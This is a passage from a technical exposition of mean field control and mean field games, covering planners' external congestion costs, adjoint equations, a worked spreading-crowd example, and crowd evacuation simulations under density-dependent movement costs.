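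In the extreme case, the cost depends on the crowd but not on the agent's position. Suppose noise from room 1 fills the building and everyone's cost is m₁, the share of the crowd in room 1. If m₁ = 0.5, an agent's cost is 0.5 wherever it goes, so the noise doesn't affect its choice. But each unit of mass in room 1 adds 1 to the population's total cost, while mass in the other rooms adds nothing. Cardaliaguet and Rainer treat this case, with a common cost F(m). The external cost term reduces to δF/δm, since averaging over people who all have the same cost changes nothing, and this term is the planner's only reason to react to the crowd.

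The external cost is also easy to find when an agent at y has cost f(y, x̄), where x̄ is the crowd's average position. One more person at x shifts x̄ in proportion to x, so the external cost is x times the average of ∂f/∂x̄ over the crowd. Its slope in x is that average, as in the earlier calculation with N agents.

### Terminal costs and finite states

A terminal cost g(x,m) follows the same rule. The planner replaces it by

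g(x,m) + ∫ (δg/δm)(y,m)(x) m(dy),

with m taken at the final time T. If the people in a room at closing time each pay 3m to get out, the planner counts 6m. Achdou and Laurière have the extra term both in the backward equation and in its terminal condition. If only the running cost is corrected, the planner counts 3m instead of 6m and so gives the final crush at the exit half its true weight. A terminal cost that does not depend on the crowd, such as the distance still to go, needs no correction.

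When there are finitely many states, m is a list of shares and the integrals become sums. The running part of the total cost is Σ m_j f_j(m), and the planner counts

f_i + Σ_j m_j · ∂f_j/∂m_i

for a person in state i. Suppose rooms 1 and 2 share their air, and everyone in them pays (m₁ + m₂)², or 0.64. A newcomer to room 1 raises that cost at the rate 2(m₁ + m₂) = 1.6 for the 80% of the crowd in the two rooms, so the external cost is 1.28. The sum has to include room 2. Differentiating only the cost of room 1 would give 0.8.

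The shares cannot vary independently, so partial derivatives need some care. If one substitutes m₃ = 1 − m₁ − m₂ before differentiating, the derivative with respect to m₁ already measures the effect of moving people from room 3 to room 1. For the original cost m₁² + m₂² + m₃², it is 2m₁ − 2m₃ = 0.6, the difference between the two rooms' marginal costs. *Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* (2020) avoids the ambiguity by using only derivatives in the directions m_j − m_i, which move mass from state i to state j.

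A state can also record a person's type. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, studies drivers who value their time differently. Suppose a trip takes as long as the share of the population on the road, and that a share of 0.2 on the road values time at 1 and a share of 0.1 values it at 3. The trip takes 0.3, which costs drivers with a low value of time 0.3 and drivers with a high value 0.9. One more driver of either type delays everyone equally, at an external cost of 0.2·1 + 0.1·3 = 0.5. This is more than the private cost to a driver with a low value of time and less than the private cost to one with a high value. If drivers were identical, the linear travel time would make the external and private costs equal, so the planner's cost would be 2 times the individual's.

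If z lists the number of drivers of each type on each route, and Az lists the costs they pay, the total cost is zᵀAz. Its derivative is (A + Aᵀ)z, where Az is the private part and Aᵀz is the external part. The two parts are equal only if A is symmetric, and it isn't when drivers value time differently. Fujishima also shows that the total cost is then neither convex nor concave, so its derivative can be equal across all the routes in use at a point that isn't the optimum.

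The next table compares the different forms. Each example is for a person in room 1, with the same shares as before (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2).

| Form of crowding cost | External cost at x | Example | Private cost | External cost | Planner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, f(m) | m·f′(m) | m/(1 − m) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power, c·m^k | k·c·m^k | 2m² | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pairwise, symmetric φ | ∫ φ(y,x) m(dy), same as the private cost | neighbouring rooms at half weight | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
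| Pairwise, one-way φ | ∫ φ(y,x) m(dy) | smoke drifting right | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Same for everyone, F(m) | (δF/δm)(m)(x) | noise equal to m₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Terminal, g(x,m) | ∫ (δg/δm)(y,m)(x) m(dy) | 3m at time T | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Finite states, f_i(m) | Σ_j m_j · ∂f_j/∂m_i | (m₁ + m₂)² in rooms 1 and 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Sometimes a coefficient in the cost depends on the crowd. A newcomer then changes the coefficient too, and the derivative has to include that effect. Thöni, Efroni and colleagues (2026) include such a term in the planner's equation in *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games*, because they use a neural network to estimate how the cost parameters vary with the density.

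### Forgetting to weight by the density

The derivative of the private cost, f′(m), is the extra cost to each person at x. Multiplying it by m gives the external cost, m·f′(m), which is the extra cost to all of them. The usual mistake is to omit the factor m.

An appendix to the paper by Thöni and colleagues contains both versions. Their penalty for being in a state with a share μ of the population is cμ². Their general equation for the planner weights the derivative by the density, so the extra term is μ·2cμ = 2cμ². According to the accompanying text, however, the planner "incurs an additional penalty of 2cμ(x)". With their value c = 2 and a share of μ = 0.5, the extra term is 1 according to the equation and 2 according to the text.

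An example with 100 people shows which is right. If 50 of them are in the state, each has a cost of 2·0.5² = 0.5. When one more person arrives, the cost per person rises to 2·0.51² = 0.5202. That adds 0.0202 for each of the 50 people already there, or 1.01 in total. The external cost is therefore about 1, twice the private cost, as expected for k = 2.

The unweighted expression is too large by a factor of 1/μ, which is 2 in a state with half the population and 10 in a state with a tenth of it. On a line or in a plane, it is too small wherever the density exceeds 1. Checking the units is a quick way to catch the mistake there. If m is in people per square metre, f′(m) is a cost per unit of density, so it must be multiplied by m before it can be added to f.

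Thöni and colleagues use this penalty to compare an equilibrium with a social optimum. Their model has three states and runs from time 0 to T = 2, with the population initially concentrated in one state. They lower the baseline rate of movement to about 0.3, so that people mostly stay where they are unless costs push them away. At this setting, their solver, which alternates between the backward and forward equations, tended to oscillate or diverge, so they had to damp its updates by a factor of 0.5. The planner empties the crowded state sooner than the self-interested agents do, but they show this only in a figure and don't report total costs or how much sooner it happens. One would expect this direction, since the planner counts three times the private crowding cost. However, we can't infer from it which of the two expressions their code used, because both push people out of the crowded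 state.

Another mistake is to calculate the crowd's total congestion cost by integrating f with respect to the density. For f = c·m², this gives G(m) = c·m³/3, which leaves out the external cost because differentiating G returns f. Santambrogio points out that the equilibrium in his models minimises ∫ G(m) dx together with the effort and position costs, while the total congestion cost is ∫ m·f(m) dx, here ∫ c·m³ dx.

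The two quantities are easy to confuse even outside this field. A background appendix of *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow* (2019) gives an energy with the terms ∫ U(ν)ν dx and ∬ W(x,y)ν(x)ν(y) dx dy, where ν is the density. It then uses U′(ν) + W∗ν for the corresponding part of the derivative, where W∗ν is the integral of W against ν. By the product rule, the first term should give U + νU′, and for a symmetric W the second should give 2W∗ν. The printed derivative is correct for the energy ∫ U(ν) dx + ½∬ W(x,y)ν(x)ν(y) dx dy. For U(ν) = ν, the correct derivative of the first term is 2ν, which pushes people away from dense places, while the printed version gives the constant 1, which doesn't push them at all.

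## Deriving the planner's equation, with an example solved by hand

When a few people join the crowd at x, the total cost changes by their private cost plus the external cost they impose. The planner controls where people go only by choosing a rule, which the Fokker–Planck equation turns into a path of densities. To find the best rule, the planner has to know how a small change of course at one moment affects all later costs.

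### Changing the rule slightly

Let α be a rule that the planner wants to test and m the density it produces. Replace α by α + εβ, where β(t,x) is any change of velocity and ε is small. The density then becomes m + εη, up to much smaller terms. Putting both into the Fokker–Planck equation and keeping the terms of order ε gives

∂η/∂t = νΔη − div(ηα) − div(mβ), with η(0,x) = 0.

The last term comes from people who change course. The other two terms arise because, from their new positions, these people follow the old rule and are subject to the same noise. The total number of people doesn't change, so η integrates to zero.

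The cost changes too. Write E for the external cost term and E_T for its counterpart at the final time:

E(t,x) = ∫ (δL/δm)(y, α(t,y), m)(x) m(t,y) dy,

E_T(x) = ∫ (δg/δm)(y, m(T))(x) m(T,y) dy.

By the product rule, the total cost changes at the rate

δJ = ∫∫ (∂L/∂a)·β m dx dt + ∫∫ (L + E) η dx dt + ∫ (g + E_T) η(T,x) dx.

The first integral contains β directly. The other two contain η, which depends on β through the linearised equation, so each new β would need its own forward calculation. On a grid with 100 time steps and 50 positions, the planner could change the rule at 5,000 points and would have to run the forward equation once for each.

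### Making the density change drop out

A standard trick avoids this. Multiply the linearised equation by a function u(t,x), which we are still free to choose, and integrate over time and space. Then integrate by parts to move the derivatives from η to u:

∫ u(T,x) η(T,x) dx = ∫∫ (∂u/∂t + νΔu + α·∇u) η dx dt + ∫∫ m β·∇u dx dt.

There is no term at time 0, because η starts at zero. Terms could also appear at the edge of the space, but Achdou and Laurière avoid them by working in a periodic space, where an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. In a room with walls, these terms vanish if nobody passes through the walls and u has zero slope perpendicular to them.

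Now let u solve

∂u/∂t + νΔu + α·∇u + L + E = 0, with u(T,x) = g(x,m(T)) + E_T(x).

With this choice, the last integral in δJ is ∫ u(T,x) η(T,x) dx. The identity above replaces it by −∫∫ (L + E) η dx dt + ∫∫ m β·∇u dx dt, and everything that contains η cancels:

δJ = ∫∫ m (∂L/∂a + ∇u)·β dx dt.

A single backward calculation therefore gives the effect of every possible β. If α is optimal, no β can lower the cost, and neither can −β, so the bracket must be zero wherever there are people. *Mean Field Control and Mean Field Game Models with Several Populations* (2018) uses the same perturbation for two interacting populations and assumes noise in every direction. This noise makes the density positive everywhere, so the bracket must be zero everywhere.

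If L is convex in the action, a zero bracket means that α(t,x) minimises L(x,a,m) + a·∇u. The minimum is the Hamiltonian, so the equation for u becomes

∂u/∂t + νΔu + H(x,m,∇u) + E = 0.

This is the planner's backward equation, and u is the *adjoint*.

Thöni and colleagues go through the same steps for finitely many states, where the planner chooses the rate a_ij at which agents jump from state i to state j. Differences replace gradients, and the backward equation is

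−du_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij (u_j − u_i) + f_i + Σ_j m_j ∂f_j/∂m_i.

Jump rates can't be negative, which changes the condition on the best action. If the best rate is zero, the planner can only raise it, so the derivative there may be positive instead of zero. The derivative may also be nonzero for a walker who is already at top speed.

Cardaliaguet and Rainer let a small fraction of the crowd follow an entirely different plan, rather than changing everyone's plan slightly. They describe a plan by the density m and the flow mα because the Fokker–Planck equation is linear in these two, so any mixture of two possible plans is also possible. Comparing costs as the fraction shrinks to zero shows that the optimal plan also solves a simpler problem, in which the crowd's influence is fixed at its value under the optimal plan and each agent's cost is its private cost plus E. This is why the planner's equation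 closely resembles the HJB equation of a single agent.

### The two systems side by side

| | Game | Planner's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Forward equation | ∂m/∂t − νΔm + div(mα) = 0 | the same |
| Initial condition | m(0,x) = m₀(x) | the same |
| Best action α(t,x) | the a that minimises L(x,a,m) + a·∇u | the same |
| Backward equation | ∂u/∂t + νΔu + H(x,m,∇u) = 0 | ∂u/∂t + νΔu + H(x,m,∇u) + E = 0 |
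| Terminal condition | u(T,x) = g(x,m(T)) | u(T,x) = g(x,m(T)) + E_T(x) |

The entries marked "the same" have the same form, but the two functions u have different slopes, so the actions and densities differ.

Achdou and Laurière say the extra terms arise because changing the common rule changes the density. They credit Bensoussan, Frehse and Yam with proving that an optimal smooth rule must satisfy the planner's system. They calculate E from the derivative of H with respect to the density, whereas the table uses the derivative of L. The results agree because, at the best action, a small change in a has no first-order effect on L + a·∇u. Cardaliaguet and Rainer define H with the opposite sign and put E on the right-hand side, but their system is otherwise the same.

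The calculation also shows what happens if everyone deviates from an equilibrium together. The game's u satisfies the backward equation without E, so the external cost no longer cancels. The bracket is still zero, since every agent is already choosing its best action. What remains is

δJ = ∫∫ E η dx dt + ∫ E_T η(T,x) dx,

which Cardaliaguet and Rainer also obtain. A small common change therefore lowers the total cost if it moves people to places where they impose lower costs on others. For an agent acting alone, the same change has no first-order effect on its own cost.

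### What u means in each problem

In the game, u is an agent's own cost to come, so the average of u(0,x) over the initial crowd is the total cost.

To interpret the planner's u, follow an agent that starts at x at time t and uses the optimal rule. The backward equation makes u fall along its path at an average rate of L + E, so

u(t,x) = expected value of { ∫ (L + E) ds + g + E_T },

with the integral running from t to T. It includes the agent's own remaining cost and everything the agent will impose on others along the way.

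This makes u the marginal effect on total cost of one more agent at x. Let V(t,m) be the lowest total cost the planner can achieve from time t onward, starting from density m. Then u(t,x) is the variational derivative of V at x. *Control on Hilbert Space and Mean Field Control* (2025) proves a formula of this kind for a model with common noise. In that formula, the derivative of V is the expected individual cost along one agent's path plus the derivative of the crowd's cost along the same path.

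The planner would adjust everybody's rule after the newcomer arrives, but this adds no other term. The old rule was optimal, so small adjustments to it have no first-order effect on the total cost.

Only differences in u between positions matter, as with any variational derivative. The difference u(t,x) − u(t,y) is the rate at which the lowest achievable total cost changes when people move from y to x at time t.

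### A crowd that spreads out

An example without noise shows all this in numbers. Agents on a line choose their velocity a and want to be far from one another. Their private cost is

L(x,a,m) = ½a² − (κ/2) ∫ (x − y)² m(dy).

The minus sign means that greater distance lowers the cost, so costs can be negative, and lower is still better. The example uses κ = 0.5, a period from 0 to T = 1, an initial variance of 1 and no terminal cost.

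If μ is the crowd's average position and V is its variance (a number that changes over time, not the planner's function V(t,m)), the integral equals (x − μ)² + V. An agent therefore cares about its distance from the average. The variance affects the agent's cost but not where it wants to go.

To solve the game, try

u(t,x) = ½P(t)(x − μ)² + R(t).

The best action is minus the slope of u, or −P(x − μ). Its average over the crowd is zero, so μ stays where it is. Inserting u into the backward equation gives

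½P′(x − μ)² + R′ − ½P²(x − μ)² − (κ/2)(x − μ)² − (κ/2)V = 0.

This has to hold at every x, so the terms with (x − μ)² and the remaining terms must each sum to zero:

P′ = P² + κ and R′ = κV/2, with P(1) = R(1) = 0.

For the planner we need the external cost. Two agents benefit equally from the distance between them, so the external cost equals the private position cost, and κ doubles:

P′ = P² + 2κ and R′ = κV, with P(1) = R(1) = 0.

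Both equations for P have the solution

P(t) = −ω tan(ω(1 − t)),

where ω = √κ = 0.707 in the game and ω = √(2κ) = 1 for the planner. Differentiating confirms it, since the derivative of the tangent is one plus its square. P is negative before the end, so agents move outward, and it reaches zero at t = 1, when there is no time left to benefit from moving.

An agent at distance s from the average moves so that s′ = −Ps. Its distance at time t is therefore

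s(t) = s(0) · cos(ω(1 − t)) / cos ω.

Everyone's distance grows by the same factor, and so does the crowd's standard deviation. By t = 1 the factor is 1/cos(0.707) = 1.315 in the game and 1/cos(1) = 1.851 under the planner.

| Time | Standard deviation, game | Standard deviation, planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.135 | 1.354 |
| 0.5 | 1.234 | 1.624 |
| 0.75 | 1.295 | 1.793 |
| 1 | 1.315 | 1.851 |

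At the start, an agent one unit from the average moves outward at a speed of 0.604 in the game and 1.557 under the planner.

For the total cost, the average effort is ½P²V. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen agents is 2V, so the average position cost is −κV. Integrating both from 0 to 1 gives these figures, each rounded separately:

| | Effort | Position cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
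| Game | 0.065 | −0.735 | −0.669 |
| Planner | 0.467 | −1.246 | −0.779 |

The planner has people spend about seven times as much effort. This raises the effort cost by 0.402, but the greater distances are worth an extra 0.511.

### Is it really a minimum?

The derivation finds only rules for which small changes have no first-order effect. Carmona and Delarue prove that such a rule is optimal if the terminal cost is convex in position and distribution, and the Hamiltonian is convex in position, distribution and action together. Their theorem doesn't cover the spreading crowd, because the benefit of distance grows with the square of the distance, which makes the position cost concave.

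No change of paths can lower the total cost. If each agent's path changes by h(t), with h(0) = 0, the first-order effect on the total cost is zero. The remaining change is the average of ½∫ h′² dt, minus κ times the integral of the variance of h. For a path change that starts at zero and lasts one unit of time, ∫ h′² dt is at least (π/2)² = 2.47 times ∫ h² dt. The extra effort is therefore at least 1.23 times the average of ∫ h² dt, while the extra benefit from distance is at most 0.5 times that average.

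If the period T exceeded π/2, or about 1.57, the planner could lower the total cost without limit by sending people ever farther apart, so there would be no optimum. An individual agent counts only half the benefit, so the agent's problem has a solution as long as T is below about 2.22. For periods between these two values, the game still has an equilibrium although the planner's problem has no solution.

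### Reading u in the example

The solutions at time 0 are below, where s is an agent's distance from the average. The middle rows split the planner's u into the agent's own cost and the cost it imposes on others.

| | Value at distance s | Average over the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| u in the game | −0.302 s² − 0.367 | −0.669 |
| Own cost to come under the planner's rule | −0.156 s² − 0.623 | −0.779 |
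| External cost to come under the planner's rule | −0.623 s² − 0.623 | −1.246 |
| u in the planner's problem | −0.779 s² − 1.246 | −2.024 |

In the game, the average of u equals the total cost, −0.669. The planner's u averages about −2.02, which is lower than the total cost of −0.779 because u also includes the benefits agents bring to one another.

However, the figure of −2.02 holds only if newcomers add to the crowd's total mass. Under Cardaliaguet and Rainer's convention, in which the external cost averages zero over the crowd, the planner's u would be −0.779 s², and its average would equal the total cost. Comparing averages is therefore a poor way to tell whether a computed u is a cost or a marginal effect.

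The coefficient of s² doesn't depend on the convention. Suppose 1% of the crowd starts two units from the average, half on each side, instead of exactly at it. The initial variance rises from 1 to 1.04. The planner's lowest total cost is proportional to the initial variance, so it falls by 4% of 0.779, or 0.0311. The planner's u gives the same change, since 0.01 times 0.779 times 2² is 0.0311.

If we do the same in the game, the reduction computed from u is 0.01 · 0.302 · 2² = 0.0121, but the total cost falls by 0.0268. The difference of 0.0147 is the fall in the other agents' costs, since their neighbours are now more distant. The game's u excludes it because u measures only the movers' own costs.

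The table also shows that an agent starting at the average gains from the planner's rule, with a cost of −0.623 compared with −0.367 in the game. It never has to move, and it benefits as everybody else spreads out. Agents far from the average have to move fastest, and those that start more than 1.32 units away do worse under the planner than in the game. If the initial positions are normally distributed, about 19% of the crowd is in this group.

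Agents also have a reason to depart from the planner's rule. The variance affects only the constant in an agent's cost, so an agent's best response when everyone else follows the planner is the same rule as in the game. An agent that switches to that rule alone has an expected cost of −0.925, averaged over starting positions, which is 0.146 lower than if it had complied. If everyone switches, the expected cost rises to −0.669.

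Conversely, if everyone moves 1% farther from their starting position than they do at the equilibrium, the total cost falls by about 0.0013. An agent that did this alone would be very slightly worse off, because its own cost is already at a minimum.

### The stochastic maximum principle

Two other methods lead to the same planner's equation. One, the *stochastic maximum principle*, follows a single agent's random path instead of the density. Carmona and Delarue change the rule slightly and track how fast each agent's position X responds. They introduce an adjoint process Y, which here is the slope of u at the agent's position, and integrate by parts along the path. The position's response then drops out, just as η did.

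When the density affects only costs and the noise is constant, as here, Y satisfies

dY = −[ ∂L/∂x + expected value of ∂/∂x (δL/δm)(X̃, ã, m)(X) ] dt + Z dW,

where the x-derivative of δL/δm acts on the position where the newcomer arrives. X̃ is the position of a second agent, drawn independently from the same crowd, and ã is its action. The expected value averages over that agent while X stays fixed, so it measures how a small step by the first agent would affect a randomly chosen other. It is the slope of E. The process Z accounts for the noise and is zero when there isn't any. The terminal value of Y has a similar extra expectation if the terminal cost depends on the crowd. In the game's version, which Carmona and colleagues write out for comparison, both expectations are missing.

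For the spreading crowd, the agent's own position cost contributes κ(X − μ) to the rate of change of Y. The expectation contributes the same amount again, so for the planner

Y′ = 2κ(X − μ) and X′ = −Y.

Setting Y = P(X − μ) gives P′ = P² + 2κ, as before. Dropping the expectation gives the game's equation. Carmona and colleagues solve a general class of linear-quadratic games by guessing, as here, that Y is a linear function of X plus a constant. The coefficient of X then satisfies a *Riccati equation*, in which the unknown appears squared. Both equations for P are of this type.

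This method doesn't need the crowd to have a density. Carmona and Delarue also allow the action to affect the strength of the noise, which the derivation above kept constant.

### Dynamic programming with the whole crowd as the state

An individual's HJB equation is an example of *dynamic programming*, which works backward in time to find the best action from each position. Position alone is not enough for the planner, because the cost depends on the whole distribution in a way that may be nonlinear, as Achdou and Laurière point out.

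In the spreading-crowd example, the planner's rule at time 0.5 sends an agent one unit from the average outward at a speed of 0.546. If we restart the problem at that moment with the agent's position as the only information, the whole crowd starts at that point. Without noise, a common rule can never separate agents who start together. Moving would only use effort, so the best speed is zero. The plan that was optimal at the start no longer looks optimal after this restart, which is known as *time inconsistency*.

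The remedy is to treat the whole distribution as the state. According to *McKean-Vlasov optimal control*, Laurière and Pironneau did this first and Bensoussan, Frehse and Yam followed, all assuming that the distribution has a density. Pham and Wei later managed without that assumption. *On The Interpretation Of The Master Equation* (2015) makes the same change of state and derives an equation with derivatives with respect to densities. With U for the variational derivative of V(t,m), this *Bellman equation* is

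∂V/∂t + ∫ [νΔU + H(x,m,∇U)] m(dx) = 0, with V(T,m) = ∫ g(x,m) m(dx).

The planner chooses the best action at every position at once, and the integral adds up the results.

For the spreading crowd, try V(t,m) = ½P(t) times the variance of m. The slope of U is then P(x − μ), the average effort is ½P² times the variance, and the average position cost is −κ times the variance. The Bellman equation becomes

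½P′ − ½P² − κ = 0,

which is P′ = P² + 2κ once more. The 2κ appears here without any calculation of an external cost, because V was the crowd's total from the start.

In general, the external cost term E appears when we differentiate the Bellman equation with respect to the density at x. The density outside H contributes νΔU + H at x, and the density inside H contributes E. The remaining terms describe how U changes as the crowd moves, so u(t,x) = U(t,m(t),x) satisfies the planner's backward equation along the optimal path.

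The *master equation* is the equation for U itself, and it holds for every possible density, not just those on one path. Once we know U, we can compute the best action for any crowd and then only have to run the forward equation. This is easy for the spreading crowd, where U depends on the density only through the average position, apart from a constant. Usually U and V depend on the whole density, which has infinitely many dimensions, so solving for either directly is much harder than solving the forward and backward equations for one initial crowd.

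Bensoussan, Huang and Yam (2025), in *A Variational Approach to Mean Field Type Control*, focus instead on the backward equation for u. They express the path of densities in terms of u by reweighting the paths that agents would follow under noise alone. This leaves a single equation for u, and they recover both the master equation and the Bellman equation from its solution. They need fewer smoothness assumptions than earlier work on these equations, but they require noise in every direction, so their theorem does not cover a noise-free crowd like the one in the example.

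## When crowding makes movement itself more costly

In the spreading crowd, moving at a given speed took the same effort at every density. On a packed staircase, the same speed takes more effort than on an empty one, but standing still takes no extra effort. Pierre-Louis Lions presented a model of this effect in his lectures at the Collège de France around 2011. In the model, the cost of speed grows with the density at the agent's own position, so the private cost no longer splits into an effort part and a crowding part.

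### The cost of speed

In the quadratic version, the private cost is

L(x,a,m) = (1 + m)^k |a|² / (4C) + ℓ(x,m).

The exponent k says how strongly crowding raises the cost of speed, C sets the scale, and ℓ contains every cost that doesn't depend on speed. Minimising L + a·p over a gives

a = −2Cp/(1 + m)^k and H(x,m,p) = −C|p|²/(1 + m)^k + ℓ(x,m).

For the same slope of u, agents move more slowly where the density is higher.

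In *An Augmented Lagrangian Method for Mean Field Type Control with Congestion* (2016), Laurière calls the first part of this cost "dynamic congestion" and a density-dependent ℓ "static congestion". Static congestion makes a crowded place unpleasant even for someone who isn't moving. Both are soft, because agents can enter any crowd if they accept the cost. Hard congestion instead caps the density. Laurière observes in the 2021 notes that a cap produces flat regions, where the density equals the cap.

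### The planner's backward equation

When the cost depends only on the density at the agent's own position, the external cost term E is m·∂H/∂m, so the planner's backward equation becomes

∂u/∂t + νΔu + H + m·∂H/∂m = 0.

The last two terms together are the derivative of m·H with respect to m, which is Pigou's product rule again.

For Lions's cost with ℓ constant, E is k·m/(1 + m) times the effort cost of one person at that place. With k = 3/4 and a density of m = 4, a newcomer therefore imposes a cost equal to 60% of one walker's effort cost there. If everyone there is standing still, the newcomer imposes no cost.

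Written out, the part of H + m·∂H/∂m that contains the slope is

−C|p|² · [ (1 − k)/(1 + m)^k + k/(1 + m)^(k+1) ].

### The density still moves with the original Hamiltonian

This formula invites a mistake. It looks like a Hamiltonian, and in the game one gets the velocity by differentiating the Hamiltonian with respect to p. But the planner's velocity is still the derivative of the original H:

∂m/∂t − νΔm + div(m·∂H/∂p) = 0, with ∂H/∂p = −2C∇u/(1 + m)^k.

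The external cost E that an agent imposes depends on its position and on how fast nearby agents are moving. Its own speed doesn't affect that cost, so E plays no part in choosing the action. E contains ∇u only because ∇u determines the speed of the nearby agents.

Differentiating the wrong expression gives the wrong velocity here because E contains ∇u. With k = 3/4 and a density of 4, the mistaken velocity is 0.4 times the correct one for the same ∇u. The mistake does not affect the velocity when crowding and effort are separate, because E then does not contain ∇u.

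### Evacuating a hall

Achdou and Laurière compared the two solutions in their 2015 paper by simulating an evacuation. A square hall, 50 metres on each side, contains rectangular obstacles and has two exits, which people reach through narrow corridors on the left and right. At the start there are 3,300 people in it. The initial density is either 0 or 4 people per square metre, so the crowd fills 825 of the hall's 2,500 square metres. (Here the density integrates to the number of people still inside, which falls as they leave.)

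The simulation covers 50 minutes, with ν = 0.012, k = 3/4 and C = 8. The private cost is

L = (1 + m)^(3/4) |a|²/32 + 1/3200,

so people pay for effort and for each unit of time they spend inside. There is no terminal cost. At the doors u is zero, because a person who gets out pays nothing more. At the walls u has zero slope in the perpendicular direction, which keeps people from walking into them.

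The game's backward equation is

∂u/∂t + 0.012 Δu − 8/(1 + m)^(3/4) · |∇u|² = −1/3200.

For the planner, the factor on |∇u|² changes to

2/(1 + m)^(3/4) + 6/(1 + m)^(7/4),

and Achdou and Laurière correctly leave the forward equation and the boundary conditions as they were.

| Density m | Factor in the game | Factor for the planner | Planner's factor divided by the game's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
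| 1 | 4.76 | 2.97 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.318 |

The factors agree in an empty hall, where there is nobody to slow down. At very high densities, their ratio approaches 1/4.

In both solutions, people hurry towards the corridors and move slowly where corridors meet, which is where the density peaks. Achdou and Laurière reported that the planner's crowd had lower peak densities and left the hall more slowly.

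A slower exit can have a lower total cost. Suppose the planner holds some people back in a part of the hall that nobody else is crossing. Each person's waiting adds 1/3200 to the total cost per unit of time, but doesn't add to anyone's effort. If they joined the queue in the corridor, everyone walking there would need more effort to keep the same speed. The delay is worthwhile if it saves more in effort cost than it adds in time cost.

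### Later simulations find a faster exit

Achdou and Laurière modelled the same hall again in 2020, with the same Hamiltonian but with ν = 0.05. The planner's crowd again had lower peak densities, but this time it left faster. Laurière's 2021 notes give the same result. Neither text explains why it differs from the 2015 result.

The later result has better support because both later texts plot the number of people still inside against time, whereas the 2015 paper shows only snapshots of the density. The larger noise may have changed the outcome, or the snapshots may have been misleading. Running the model with ν = 0.012 and counting the people inside would show which explanation is right.

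A simple calculation shows why a planner might want people to hurry. Consider a steady stream of people in a long corridor, without noise and with the costs of the hall. Measure speed so that a person alone would walk at speed 1, and measure cost so that this person pays 1 per metre for effort and 1 per metre for time. At density m and speed v, the cost per metre is then

(1 + m)^(3/4) · v + 1/v.

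In the game, each person takes the density m as given and chooses the speed v = (1 + m)^(−3/8). At a density of 4, the speed is 0.547, so 4 · 0.547 = 2.19 people pass each point per unit of time and width. The planner can keep the same flow at a different density, as long as m·v stays at 2.19.

| | Density | Speed | Effort per metre | Time cost per metre | Total per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
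| Game | 4 | 0.547 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 3.66 |
| Planner | 2.37 | 0.922 | 2.30 | 1.08 | 3.38 |

The planner's stream is thinner and faster, and each person's trip costs 7.6% less. Nobody in the game has a reason to speed up alone, because only the others would benefit from the thinner stream.

The velocity mistake would reverse this result. At a density of 4, the speed is 0.865 under the planner and 0.547 in the game. A program with the wrong velocity would give 0.346 for the planner, who would then seem to slow people down.

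In the hall, the planner has reason to keep people out of the corridors for a while and to move them along quickly once they are in. Both lower the density in the corridors, which fits the one finding that all three texts share. But they have opposite effects on the exit time, which could rise or fall.

*Mean Field Game and Control for Switching Hybrid Systems* (2024, hereafter the *Switching Hybrid Systems* paper) also simulates 3,300 people evacuating a room, but during the evacuation some obstacles disappear and then the right-hand door widens. As in the later results, the planner's crowd leaves faster. The *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum, is 1.0181, so the planner lowers the total cost by less than 2%.

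Laurière varied the exponent k in the original hall and found that the price of anarchy is exactly 1 at k = 0 and rises as k increases.

### When the planner's problem is convex

The planner's problem becomes easier to analyse if we again describe a plan by the density m and the flow z = m·a, in which the Fokker–Planck equation is linear. The cost at each point is then

m·L = (1 + m)^k |z|² / (4C·m) + m·ℓ(x,m).

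If this expression is convex in m and z together, mixing two plans never costs more than the average of their costs. The planner then faces a convex optimisation problem with a linear constraint, so any plan that satisfies the first-order conditions is a global minimum. The first term is convex when k is at most 1, and the second is convex when m·ℓ is convex in m.

To see what goes wrong for larger k, replace 1 + m by m and drop the constant, so that the effort cost at a point is m^(k−1)|z|². Take two places of equal size. In the first, the density is 1 and the flow is 3. In the second, the density is 5 and everyone stands still. Their average effort cost is 4.5, whatever k is. Now spread both people and flow evenly, so that each place has a density of 3 and a flow of 1.5:

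| Exponent k | Average effort cost, moving and standing people apart | Average effort cost, evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

With k = 2, sending a thin stream past a dense, motionless crowd has a lower cost than moving everyone slowly together. Several good plans may then exist that differ in who moves and who waits, and a plan halfway between two of them may be worse than either. With 1 + m in the cost, convexity fails only at densities above 2/(k − 1), which is 4 for k = 1.5.

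In *Mean field type control with congestion*, Achdou and Laurière (2016) use convexity to prove that the planner's system has exactly one solution. Their cost contains m^k with 0 ≤ k < 1. They also assume that m·ℓ is strictly convex, that ℓ grows like a power of m, and that the initial density is positive everywhere.

The proof pairs the planner's problem with the problem of choosing u to maximise a certain quantity. The maximum equals the planner's lowest possible total cost, so any trial u gives a lower bound on the total cost of every possible plan. This bound helps check how close a computed plan is to the optimum.

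The solutions are *weak*, meaning they satisfy the equations in an averaged sense and may lack some of the derivatives that appear in those equations. Achdou and Laurière needed weak solutions because they couldn't rule out the density falling to zero somewhere.

### Why the game is not an optimisation problem

Both of the planner's equations come from a single function, Φ = m·H. Its derivative with respect to m is H + m·∂H/∂m, which appears in the backward equation. Its derivative with respect to p is m·∂H/∂p, the flow in the forward equation.

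Suppose the game also came from a single function Φ in this way. The game has H alone in its backward equation and the same flow in its forward equation, so Φ would have to satisfy

∂Φ/∂m = H and ∂Φ/∂p = m·∂H/∂p.

Differentiate the first with respect to p and the second with respect to m. The results are ∂H/∂p and ∂H/∂p + m·∂²H/∂m∂p. These are the same mixed derivative of Φ, so they must be equal, which requires

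m·∂²H/∂m∂p = 0.

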